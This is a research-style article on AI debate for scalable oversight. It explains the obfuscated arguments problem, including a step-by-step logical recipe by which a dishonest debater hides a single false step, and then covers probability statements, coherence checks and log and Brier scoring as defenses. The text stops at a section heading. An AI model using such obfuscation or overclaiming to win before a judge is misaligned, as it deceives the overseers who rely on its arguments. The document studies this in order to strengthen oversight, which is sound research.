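# Stated probabilities and calibration scoring as a defense against obfuscated arguments in AI debate

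## How a long argument can hide its error in a debate

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check. Two AI systems argue over an answer, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks a winner. The judge is a person or a model standing in for one. The verdict sets both systems' rewards, so training pushes them toward whatever wins debates. If true answers win reliably, the systems should learn to give true answers, even on questions far too hard for the judge. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work is too complex for people to review directly.

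In AI debate, a debater can sometimes defend a false answer with a long argument that contains one error neither side can find. Some researchers hope to address this by having debaters state probabilities instead of calling each step true or false.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the original debate game, which is zero-sum. Both debaters see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements for a judge to read. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation, and Alice proposes Alaska while Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Rather than list everything relevant to the choice, the debaters follow one line of objection and reply until they reach a statement that the judge can assess and the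 losing side cannot answer. The scheme depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which the paper treats as an empirical question for each setting.

Later versions of debate use a stricter format called recursive decomposition. A debater divides a claim into subclaims that jointly support it, the opponent disputes one of them, and the first debater divides that one in turn. This repeats until they reach a leaf, a subclaim simple enough for the judge to assess directly. If q is the number of subclaims per claim (the width) and d is the number of levels (the depth), the full tree has q^d leaves. With a width of 2 and a depth of 20, the tree has more than a million leaves, and a single debate reaches only one of them.

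Barnes, Christiano and colleagues give a small example in *Writeup*. A dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight, and supports this by claiming that five are up to 10 and four are between 10 and 20. The second figure is right, so the honest debater disputes the first. The dishonest debater must then split the five, and claims that two of them are from 6 to 10. The judge can check those five numbers and see that only 7 is prime.

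If a total is false, at least one of its two parts must be false, so a false claim at the top means there is a false claim at every level below it. An opponent who can recognize the false part each time will reach a false leaf. If the top claim is true and its defender has divided it honestly, no route leads to a false leaf. A leaf that is found to be true is therefore evidence about the whole tree, but only because a capable opponent chose the route to it, and a leaf picked at random would give the judge almost no evidence.

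In an idealized version of debate, Irving and colleagues replaced the judge with an efficient algorithm and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. They showed that the best play then yields correct answers to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. This result depends on the unlimited computing power, which guarantees that the honest debater always knows which subclaim is false.

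### The physics debates

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested the debate game with people in every role. Barnes and colleagues report that the debaters understood the physics well and the judges did not. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that require a careful grasp of concepts but little calculation. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes per debate. It set the target that high because a small statistical edge over a baseline would not have shown that honesty had a systematic advantage.

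Free-form debates failed to reach it. The dishonest debater could dodge questions and steer the talk away from weak points. The team then imposed rounds, in which each side made two to four short claims, raised objections, and carried one disputed claim into the next round. Dishonest debaters turned to ambiguity, letting "the iceberg" include its air bubble in one round and exclude it in another. Against this the team introduced cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, one that does not know what has happened since. (With people, the team had to approximate the copy.)

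One problem remained after these repairs, because the rules let an argument stand unless a debater could show a flaw in it. Elizabeth Barnes ran into this problem while arguing both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But when she argued the dishonest side, she could use Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to claim that one pipe would squirt farther. When she argued the honest side, she was fairly sure that this claim was wrong but could not point to the mistake.

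In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano named this difficulty the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. An obfuscated argument has a flaw that both debaters know exists but neither can locate. A few bad steps make the argument invalid, but it is too large for anyone to find them by looking through it. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

A debater in that position has to choose branches blindly. Suppose an argument contains k errors and each round splits what remains into two halves, of which the debater pursues one. Each blind choice discards about half of the remaining errors, so about one is left after roughly log₂ k rounds, and further rounds will probably discard that one too. With a single error and 20 rounds, the chance of ending on it is about one in a million. In nearly every such debate, the judge will check a true leaf and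 reward the dishonest debater.

Barnes and Christiano wrote that, as far as they could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. This is suggestive but not strong evidence that such arguments are common. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, Barnes said that the team had made a number of these arguments and inspected them by eye, but had not robustly shown the effect by experiment. But the problem did arise in ordinary play, rather than in a puzzle built to produce it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, take that as a sign that trained debaters may drift toward obfuscation in some settings. The problem remains open, and Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, list it among the limitations that recent work on debate has focused on.

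### Knowing that a number is composite without knowing its factors

Suppose, for example, that x is the product of two very large primes chosen at random, and the question is whether x is prime. A computer can answer this quickly without finding either factor. If p is an odd prime, then dividing 2^(p − 1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 is not prime, and the calculation doesn't use its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test, which programs use in practice, refines this idea.

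Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe how a dishonest debater can argue that x is prime. The debater divides the numbers between 1 and x into q intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. When the opponent disputes an interval, the debater divides it into q smaller ones and makes the same claim about each. Since x has only two prime factors, at most two of the intervals in any round contain a factor.

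Both debaters can run the primality test, so both know that at least one of these claims is false. To identify which one, the honest debater would have to know roughly where a factor lies, and doing this every round would amount to factoring x. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Its smaller factor lies below the square root, so about a thousand correct choices between halves would identify it. Nobody knows an efficient way to make those choices for numbers of this kind, and the security of the RSA cryptosystem depends on that. The honest debater won the debate about the count of primes up to 20 because each half was as easy to check as the whole. Here the dishonest debater has divided a claim that is easy to check into parts that are hard to check.

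The honest debater can only reply that at least one of the steps is wrong and that they don't know which. This reply is true and reasonable, but a dishonest debater can say the same thing about a correct argument. Suppose the honest debater supports the answer "composite" with a two-step proof that the primality test works. The first step is that a certain lemma is true, and the second is that the lemma implies the test never errs when it calls a number composite. The dishonest debater can answer that one of the two steps contains a mistake somewhere in its long justification. If the judge gives weight to this reply, they will reject long arguments that are true, but they will accept false ones if they ignore it.

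Checking a few steps hardly helps the judge tell an honest argument from a dishonest one, because almost every step in the dishonest one is correct too.

Barnes and Christiano did not think that this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could probably persuade a judge that a mistake in a proof about primality tests is far easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048, so the opponent's failure to find a mistake is some evidence for the proof. They worried that the physics arguments offered no similar way to tell honest from dishonest. Length and complexity do not distinguish the dishonest arguments, because the honest ones were long too. Two honest argument trees already had around 30 nodes each with less than half of the tree written out. Asking whether an argument matches the debater's real reasons does not help either, because an expert may know an answer through trained intuition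 about such problems and must then build a quite different argument that a layperson can follow step by step.

A judge can check every step with enough effort, but then the debate adds little, since each side could write out its full argument for the judge to read. Barnes and Christiano argue, in terms of complexity theory, that when debaters have limited computing power, the conclusions a judge can trust shrink from PSPACE to MA, roughly the problems whose answers come with a written proof short enough to check efficiently.

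The chance that random checks will find an error depends on how many false leaves it takes to make the conclusion false. Suppose that an argument has a million leaves and that one false leaf is enough. If there is only one, a thousand random checks will find it with a probability of one in a thousand. If instead the conclusion stays true unless more than 1% of the leaves are false, a thousand random checks of a failed argument will miss every false leaf less than once in 20,000 tries. Chen and colleagues use the second kind of argument to do without the second debater. For the first kind, they cite an impossibility proof by other researchers. The intuition behind the proof is that the verifier has to check every answer when the result depends on all of them being right.

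### A recipe that leaves one false step in four

Barnes and Christiano gave a construction in formal logic for obfuscated arguments that needs only a supply of statements whose truth nobody in the debate knows, not a special hard problem such as factoring. In logic, "X implies Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false.

Let F be the false claim. The dishonest debater picks a statement A with a 50% chance of being true, and divides F into two subclaims:

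- (1) A
- (2) A implies F

To defend (1), the debater picks another statement B, also 50% likely, and divides again:

- (1.1) B implies A
- (1.2) (B implies A) implies A

To defend (2), the debater does the same with a third statement C:

- (2.1) C implies (A implies F)
- (2.2) (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F)

At each division, the two subclaims together entail the claim above them, so the error must be in one of the four leaves.

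Suppose A is true. Then (1.1) and (1.2) both hold, because each is an implication that ends in a true statement. But "A implies F" is false, because F is false. If C is true, (2.1) is false because it leads from a true statement to a false one, and (2.2) is true because it starts from a false statement. If C is false, (2.1) is true and (2.2) is false, for the same reasons. Now suppose A is false. Then "A implies F" is true, so both leaves under (2) hold, and which leaf under (1) fails depends on whether B is true.

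| Situation | (1.1) | (1.2) | (2.1) | (2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true, C true | true | true | false | true |
| A true, C false | true | true | true | false |
| A false, B true | false | true | true | true |
| A false, B false | true | false | true | true |

Every row has exactly one false leaf. If B and C each have a 50% chance of being true whether or not A is true, each leaf has a one-quarter chance of being the false one. An honest debater who is certain that F is false and fully understands the trick still picks a true leaf three times out of four.

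The odd form of the second division makes the recipe repeatable. It replaces any claim G with "B implies G" and "(B implies G) implies G". If G is true, both replacements are true. If G is false, exactly one of them is false, and B determines which. If the original claim is false, each level of division therefore doubles the number of leaves but keeps exactly one of them false, so after ten levels the error is in one of 1,024 leaves.

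Outside formal logic, the method is looser. The debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should be substantial enough that, if it is false, assuming it helps to prove the answer. The debater argues for the subclaim, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to derive a false answer easily. This is less certain to work in ordinary language than in formal logic, because it depends on finding enough plausible subclaims whose truth the opponent does not know.

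### What a true-or-false verdict throws away

Suppose an argument has 1,000 leaves, exactly one of which is false, and the judge cannot tell which. Each leaf is then 99.9% likely to be true. A judge who must call each leaf true or false will sensibly call it true, and will be right 999 times in 1,000. But the conclusion depends on all the leaves together, so the argument does not establish it. A dishonest debater relies on the judge treating 99.9% as certain, which ignores a 0.1% chance of error at each leaf. Over 1,000 leaves, those chances add up to one expected error.

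Letting debaters state probabilities does not fix this problem if the judge still only names a winner. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim that is 98% likely to be true. If an honest debater says 98% and a dishonest one says 99.99%, the dishonest debater looks better whenever the claim turns out true, which is 98% of the time. Training debaters to maximize wins will therefore teach them to overclaim. Differences of this size mattered in the physics debates. In the honest trees that Barnes and Christiano displayed, the largest disagreement over any leaf was between roughly 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

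Irving and colleagues recognized part of this problem in 2018. For arguments that combine several pieces of weak evidence, they suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated their confidence in it. They also described, but did not resolve, the case of a dishonest debater who simulates a random process and chooses the noise so that every step looks plausible while the final result is extremely improbable.

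In the proposed defense, debaters attach a probability to each subclaim, so that 99.9% stays distinct from certainty. A coherence check then tests whether these probabilities fit one another and the logic that connects the claims. For example, a debater who gives 99% to each of two subclaims that together entail F cannot also give F only 50%. A scoring rule also compares the stated probabilities with whatever the judge can verify, so a debater who claims 99.99% where 98% is right gets a lower score on average than one who states 98%. Barnes and Christiano had adopted a scoring rule by 2020 and still counted obfuscated arguments as unsolved, so scoring alone was not enough in the form they tried.

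## What coherence requires of the probabilities of subclaims

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain on Monday and a 50% chance of rain on Tuesday. These are marginal probabilities, because each concerns one day alone. They do not show how the two days are connected. If wet weather comes in long spells, the conditional probability of rain on Tuesday given rain on Monday might be 90%, so the joint probability of rain on both days is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. If a dry day always follows a wet one, the conditional and joint probabilities are both 0. A joint distribution removes this ambiguity by giving a probability to every combination of wet and dry days, and every marginal and conditional probability can be calculated from it by addition and division.

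A set of stated probabilities is coherent if at least one joint distribution produces all of them. In a debate, the probabilities are for claims, and the joint distribution must give probability 0 to any logically impossible combination of true and false claims. For example, if two subclaims together entail a larger claim, the case where both subclaims are true and the larger claim is false must have probability 0.

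*Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) repeats a small example from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson. If A has a probability of 0.8 and B has a probability of 0.3, then "A implies B" cannot have a probability of 0.6. The implication fails when A is true and B is false, which has a probability of at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the implication has a probability of at most 0.5. The same arithmetic applies to a debater who defends a conclusion F through "A" and "A implies F", as in the logical recipe for obfuscated arguments.

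The mathematician Bruno de Finetti used bets to argue for coherence. He treated a stated probability as the price at which the person stating it will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. A Dutch book is a set of trades at those prices that loses the person money however the claims turn out. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) describes a doctor who believes that every patient with a certain disease has at least two of three genes, while the data show each gene in 60% of patients. These conflict because the data imply an average of 1.8 of the genes per patient, and the doctor's belief requires an average of at least two.

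Suppose Alice will trade tickets at the prices implied by both her hypothesis and the data. Bob buys three tickets from her at 60 cents each, one for each gene, and each pays $1 if the patient has that gene. He also sells her three tickets at $1 each, one for each pair of genes, and each pays $1 if the patient has at least one gene of that pair. Under her hypothesis, the pair tickets are certain to pay. Alice loses 20 cents if the patient has one or two of the genes, and $1.20 if the patient has none or all three.

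De Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists exactly when no joint distribution fits the prices. One direction follows from averaging: if some distribution fits, every trade breaks even on average under it, so no set of trades can lose in every case. Bob needs no medical knowledge to find these trades. This is useful for debate because a judge can likewise detect an incoherent set of probabilities without knowing which claims are true. Researchers can test language models for consistency in the same way.

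### A hundred steps at 99%

Many arguments need all of their steps to hold. Let the steps have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, and call 1 − pᵢ the doubt about step i. The probability that every step holds is at most the smallest pᵢ, because the whole argument holds only when that step does. It is also at least 1 minus the sum of the doubts, because the chance of at least one failure is no greater than all the separate chances of failure added together. So:

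max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ)) ≤ P(all steps hold) ≤ min pᵢ

If an argument has 100 independent steps, each with probability 0.99, the probability that all of them hold is 0.99^100, or about 0.366. Without independence, the bounds allow anything from 0 to 0.99. The probability is 0.99 if all the steps depend on the same assumption and fail together 1% of the time. It is 0 if exactly one step is always wrong and each is equally likely to be that step, which is the pattern of an obfuscated argument.

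Checking only the marginal probabilities therefore hardly constrains the conclusion. If an argument has at least 100 steps, a debater who gives every step 99% can coherently give the whole argument any probability from 0% to 99%.

The check is much stronger when the doubts are small enough that their sum stays well below 1. With 100 steps at 0.999 each, the doubts add up to 0.1, so the whole argument has a probability of at least 0.9. The probability is 0.905 if the steps are independent, and the upper bound is 0.999. A debater who accepts those 100 numbers can no longer call the argument worthless. But with 1,000 steps at 0.999, the lower bound is 0 again. A tree with width 2 and depth 20 has about a million leaves, so their average doubt would have to be about one in ten million to guarantee 0.9. If each leaf has a probability of 96%, a figure from the physics debates, 25 leaves are enough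 to bring the lower bound to 0.

The lower bound also restricts a debater who rejects an argument. To give the whole argument a probability of 0, a debater must state doubts about its steps that add up to at least 1. For example, the debater can coherently give each of 100 steps a 1% chance of being wrong, but can't be certain that every step is right. At every level of a decomposition, if the subclaims entail the claim above them, the doubts about the subclaims must add up to at least the doubt about that claim. A debater who is certain that the top claim is false must therefore state doubts about the leaves that total at least 1, but with a million leaves the average doubt can be as low as one in a million.

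An argument's lower bound always applies to its conclusion, but its upper bound may not. A flawed proof can have a true conclusion, so a debater can coherently think that a proof is probably flawed and that the theorem is almost certainly true. The upper bound does apply if the conclusion is true only when every subclaim is true. For example, "This number has no factors up to its square root" meets this condition if the subclaims divide that range into intervals and each rules out factors in one of them.

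### Answers that depend on one another

By 2020, Barnes and Christiano were using rules that let debaters state probabilities, and they called one resulting difficulty "dependent answers". A dishonest debater argues that claims A and B together show the honest answer to be wrong. The honest debater is confident in that answer for other reasons, so is sure that A and B are not both true, but does not know which is false. The natural reply is to give each claim a probability of 50%. A judge who treats the claims as independent then concludes there is a 25% chance that both are true, which is much higher than the honest debater believes.

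Barnes and Christiano responded by making the answers conditional. When one debater writes a series of questions, both debaters answer each new question on the assumption that the debater who wrote it answered the earlier ones correctly. The honest debater now says that A is 50% likely, and that B is 0% likely given A. Multiplying these gives 0, the intended probability that both are true.

For longer arguments, the probability that all the steps hold is likewise the probability of step 1, times the probability of step 2 given step 1, times the probability of step 3 given the first two, and so on. If 100 steps each have a marginal probability of 99% and exactly one is wrong, these factors are 99/100, 98/99, 97/98 and so on down to 1/2, and finally 0. The table compares this case with two others that have the same marginal probabilities.

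| How the errors occur | Step 2, given step 1 | Step 50, given the 49 before it | Step 100, given the 99 before it | All steps hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one step is wrong | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0 | 0 |
| Each step fails independently | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.366 |
| All steps fail together or none does | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |

Conditioning lets an honest debater express a belief that marginal probabilities cannot convey, but it does not make that belief easy to check. In the first row, the strongest statement is that step 100 must fail if the other 99 hold. A judge who examines step 100 alone will find it true 99% of the time, but this does not refute the statement, because the error may be in another step. To refute it, the judge would have to establish that all 100 steps are true. Coherence also doesn't determine what probabilities the debater should state conditional on a combination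 of claims they consider impossible. If B has a probability of 0 given A, then the probability of a third claim given both A and B is 0 divided by 0. Like the scoring rule adopted alongside it, conditioning did not solve the obfuscated arguments problem.

### Why a joint distribution needs 2^q numbers

Another solution is to ask for the joint distribution, which has four entries for A and B. The honest debater who is sure that exactly one of them is true gives 50% to "A true, B false", 50% to "A false, B true", and 0 to the other two combinations. Both marginals are still 50%, but now the judge can see that the debater rules out both claims being true.

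Each of q subclaims is either true or false, so there are 2^q combinations. Their probabilities must add up to 1, so 2^q − 1 of them can be chosen freely. Describing the whole distribution with conditional probabilities takes just as many numbers: one for the first claim, two for the second (one for each answer to the first), four for the third, and so on. The 2020 rule needs only q numbers because it follows a single path, on which whoever wrote the questions is always right. That is enough when the conclusion needs every subclaim to be true, but not for a conclusion such as "at least two of these three measurements are accurate", which may be true even if the first is inaccurate.

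A table that gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims needs 1,024 entries for ten subclaims, about a million for twenty and about a billion for thirty. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, Hanson (2003) judged such a table infeasible for betting markets on combinations of more than roughly thirty yes-or-no events. A hundred subclaims would need about 10^30 entries, too many to be practical even with better computers.

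Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep these tables small in prover-estimator debate by fixing the width q and never requiring a distribution over the whole tree. In each round, one debater gives a joint distribution for the q subclaims of a single claim. If a hundred steps are arranged as ten groups of ten, each group needs a table of 1,024 entries, and so does the top level. A debate that follows one route uses only two of these tables. Each table implies a probability for the claim above it, which should match the probability the debater gave that claim in the previous round. The protocol rewards the opponent for pointing out a mismatch.

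Large joint distributions sometimes have short descriptions too. Hanson discusses networks that list the few other events on which each event directly depends. If each of thirty claims depends directly on at most two others, 120 numbers are enough. Even the case of 100 steps with exactly one error fits this format if one adds, after each step, a claim that there has been no error so far. Each step then depends directly only on the added claim before it. But someone has to find such a description, and calculating with it can still be hard. Hanson notes that in networks with many loops, computing most of the marginal probabilities exactly is typically infeasible.

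### Checking a long list of linked claims

Deciding whether a list of probabilities is coherent is called probabilistic satisfiability. It is easy for a handful of claims, but Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

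Their proof starts from the puzzle of whether every point in a set, where lines join certain pairs of points, can be colored red, green or blue so that no line joins two points of the same color. For each point, they write three claims, "this point is red", "this point is green" and "this point is blue", and give each a probability of one third. They then add the claims that no point has two colors and that no two joined points share a color, and give each of these a probability of one.

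If these probabilities are coherent, the three claims about each point exclude one another and their probabilities add up to 1, so every possible case gives each point exactly one color. Any such case therefore solves the puzzle. Conversely, if the puzzle has a solution, rotating the three colors gives two more, and giving each of the three solutions probability one third reproduces every number on the list. Anyone who could always check coherence quickly could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

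Each statement in this proof involves at most two basic claims. If the statements were simply true or false, a computer could quickly decide whether they are consistent, so adding probabilities makes the problem hard. Georgakopoulos and colleagues show that the problem is just as hard for lists of conditional probabilities, which means that the conditioning rule of 2020 does not avoid it. A debater who learns that one claim is true should also revise the probabilities of all the claims linked to it. In *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, Hanson (2007) points out that updating a full set of linked probabilities is also NP-complete in the worst case.

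These results are about the worst case, and a debate can avoid some of the difficulty. If m probabilities are coherent, there is always a short proof, which lists at most m + 1 combinations of true and false claims with a weight on each. For the 100 steps at 99% and a conclusion at 0%, the proof is a list of 100 cases, each with a different step wrong and a weight of 1%. A judge could ask the debater for such a list and add up the weights. Proving that probabilities are incoherent is harder. A Dutch book is short, but confirming that its bets lose money in every combination may require searching through a huge number of them.

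The tree structure of a debate also makes coherence easier to check. If the only logical links are those between each claim and its own subclaims, each of these small groups can be checked separately, because distributions that agree on the claims they share can be joined into one for the whole tree. Separate checks are not enough when branches are linked in some other way. For example, two branches may rely on the same lemma under different names, with a probability of 95% in one and 20% in the other. Each group can then pass its own check even though the whole tree is incoherent, and a debate that follows only one branch will not expose the conflict.

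### Uncertainty about facts that logic settles

The logical links discussed so far have all been stated by someone. Full coherence requires the probabilities to respect every logical link, including those that nobody has noticed.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, since a true statement is implied by every statement. Under the laws of probability, a claim is at least as likely as anything that implies it. So if the digit is a 7, a fully coherent reasoner must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2. If it is some other digit, the same reasoning requires the claim to have a probability of 0. A person who hasn't calculated the digit and sensibly says 10% is incoherent by this standard.

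The honest debater in the primality example has the same problem. The numbers from 2 up to the square root of x are divided into 100 intervals, exactly one of which contains a factor of x. Arithmetic settles whether a given interval contains the factor, so the only fully coherent probabilities are 0 and 1. The honest statement that each interval is 99% likely to be free of factors therefore violates full coherence. A bookmaker who knew the factor could pick the interval that contains it, sell this debater a 99-cent ticket that pays $1 if that interval is free of factors, and never have to pay out.

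*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about Dutch books in general. A bookmaker only needs to know one logical fact that the other person doesn't, so avoiding every Dutch book requires knowing all the consequences of one's beliefs. If a debate demanded full coherence, it would punish honest debaters for failing to solve the problems that make obfuscation possible. A workable check has to be limited to links that the decomposition states or that the debaters can demonstrate, although an opponent could still exploit links that an honest debater has missed.

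Logical induction proposes a standard for reasoners with limited computing power to aim for instead. It treats probabilities as daily prices in a market, where a share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true, while a slow process proves theorems one after another. The prices meet the standard if no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited loss. The efficiency requirement excludes traders who would need to factor an enormous number to find a good trade.

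Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this standard. Its probabilities become coherent as time goes to infinity, and long before that they come to reflect patterns that an efficient trader could exploit. If nobody can efficiently predict the later digits of π, the algorithm learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a particular one of them is a 7. It also learns to respect relationships between claims that it cannot yet settle. For example, if a program can produce only one output, the probabilities of "the output is 0" and "the output is 1" should add up to at most 1, even before anyone has run the program.

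This supports the view that 99% for each interval is a reasonable answer, given what the debater can compute, but it does not give a judge a usable check. The guarantees apply only eventually, with poor bounds on how long that takes, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". A debater whose probabilities would eventually become coherent might still be badly incoherent about the claims in today's debate.

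### Coherent and false

A coherent set of probabilities can also be wrong. Suppose that x is composite, but the dishonest debater says that each of the 100 intervals is certain to contain no factor of x, and that x is certain to be prime. These 101 probabilities are coherent because they would all be correct if x were prime.

The opponent can try to expose the error by adding claims to the list, such as "the primality test reports that x is composite" and "the test never errs when it reports that a number is composite". If the dishonest debater accepts both as certain, the list becomes incoherent, because together they imply that x is not prime. But the debater can restore coherence by giving the second claim a probability of 0. The false belief is then about the proof of the test, where the opponent may be able to attack it more easily. This helps the opponent, but only if they have such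 a claim to add.

Without such a claim, a coherence check gives the judge no reason to prefer either debater's list of probabilities. The honest debater gives 99% to each interval and 0% to the claim that x is prime, while the dishonest debater gives 100% to everything, and both lists are coherent given the stated links.

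## Scoring the probabilities a debater states

To choose between two coherent lists of probabilities, a judge has to compare them with facts. Suppose someone factors x. The honest debater gave each of the 100 intervals a 99% chance of containing no factor, and 99 of them turn out to contain none. The dishonest debater, who said 100%, was wrong about the remaining one.

A forecaster is calibrated if, of all the claims to which they give probability p, a share p turns out to be true. The honest debater's 99% meets this standard exactly. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, because any single claim is either true or false. If a claim given 99% turns out to be false, the forecaster may have been overconfident, or the claim may have been the one in a hundred that a calibrated forecaster would expect to be false.

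Training needs a reward for each debate, and a scoring rule can supply one because it turns a single forecast and its outcome into a number. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if stating any other probability gives a worse expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the idea back at least to 1952. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), researchers in meteorology, economics and psychology developed it during the 1970s into a systematic way to assess forecasts.

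### The Brier score and the log score

Let s be the stated probability, and let x be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The two most common rules are:

- Brier score: (s − x)², where lower is better
- Log score: ln s if the claim is true and ln(1 − s) if it is false, where higher is better

Suppose a debater believes that the claim has probability p. The expected Brier score for stating s is

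p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p)

The debater's statement does not affect the last term, so the best choice is s = p, and any other choice raises the average penalty by (s − p)².

For the log score, the expected value is p ln s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s). Its slope is p/s − (1 − p)/(1 − s), which is positive when s is below p and negative when s is above p. The best choice is again s = p. The average cost of stating something else is

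p ln(p/s) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − s))

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. For example, a rule might give a debater who states probability s a score of s points if the claim is true and 1 − s points if it is false. A debater who believes 60% then expects 0.52 points for stating 60%, but 0.60 points for stating 100%. Healy shows in *Incentive Compatible Belief Elicitation* that under this linear rule a debater does best by stating 100% for any belief above 50% and 0% for any belief below it.

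A judge could also give one point to any debater whose stated probability was on the correct side of 50%. Gneiting and Raftery classify this rule as proper but not strictly proper. A debater can't raise its expected score by misstating its probability, but it has no incentive to state it exactly, since 98% and 99.99% always receive the same score.

### Calibrated forecasts that say little

A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about individual claims. If 70 out of 100 claims are true, a debater who knows only this base rate can give every claim 70% and be perfectly calibrated. In Gneiting and Raftery's weather example, a forecast of the July 4 temperature in Seattle that uses only past records for that date is calibrated by construction but often too vague to be of much use.

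Now suppose two other debaters can sort the same claims into two groups of 50, with 45 true claims in one group and 25 in the other. One debater states accurate probabilities, 90% for each claim in the first group and 50% for each claim in the second. The other adds ten percentage points to each, stating 100% and 60%.

| Debater | Stated probabilities | Cost of miscalibration | Gain from sorting | Mean Brier score |
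|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the base rate | 70% for all | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Sorts and is calibrated | 90% and 50% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Sorts and is overconfident | 100% and 60% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

The middle columns come from a decomposition of the Brier score that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* presents it as a comparison of three forecasts. The overconfident debater's mean score is 0.18. Replacing each stated probability with the share of true claims in its group improves the score to 0.17, so miscalibration added 0.01. Using the base rate for every claim gives 0.21, so sorting the claims into groups improved the score by 0.04, from 0.21 to 0.17. Forecasters call these two amounts reliability and resolution. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the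 decomposition to proper scores in general.

The overconfident debater is miscalibrated but still scores better than the calibrated debater who knows only the base rate. A judge who rewarded calibration alone would prefer the less informative forecasts. A proper score accounts for both calibration and informativeness, and is easier to use when there are few outcomes. *Weighted Brier Score Decompositions for Topically Heterogenous Forecasting Tournaments* notes that the separate components require rounded forecasts and that the usual estimates are biased.

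In the obfuscated argument about primality, neither debater can tell which interval contains the factor. The honest debater's 99% for each interval is just the base rate, but it is the best estimate available. Its mean Brier score is 0.0099, against 0.01 for the dishonest debater's 100%. The difference is tiny because the single error is averaged over 100 intervals.

### Overclaiming a 98% chance

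Barnes and Christiano adopted a scoring rule to stop debaters from overclaiming, as when a dishonest debater states a probability of 99.99% for a claim that is 98% likely to be true. The table compares this overclaim with an honest 98%.

| Outcome | Log score for 98% | Log score for 99.99% | Brier score for 98% | Brier score for 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is true (98% of the time) | −0.020 | −0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.00000001 |
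| Claim is false (2% of the time) | −3.91 | −9.21 | 0.9604 | 0.9998 |
| Average | −0.098 | −0.184 | 0.01960 | 0.01999… ≈ 0.0200 |

The dishonest debater scores better 98% of the time, but only by 0.020 nats. The honest debater scores better the other 2% of the time, by 5.3 nats, and so leads by about 0.086 nats on average. Overclaiming is therefore the better strategy if the reward depends only on who scores better, but honesty earns more on average if the reward is the difference in scores.

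Barnes and Christiano chose the log score for this reason. They describe it as the KL distance or, informally, as the amount of evidence for one debater over the other. The difference between two debaters' log scores is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome. If the claim is false, the honest debater gave that outcome 2% and the dishonest debater gave it 0.01%, so the ratio is 200 and the scores differ by its natural logarithm, 5.3. The 2020 rules called for training each debater to maximize its expected score instead of its chance of winning.

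Rewarding each debater with their own score minus their opponent's keeps the game zero-sum. It also preserves the incentive to be honest, as long as a debater's statement cannot influence the opponent's. That condition holds if both state their probabilities at the same time, but may fail if they take turns.

### Why a prize for the best score distorts forecasts

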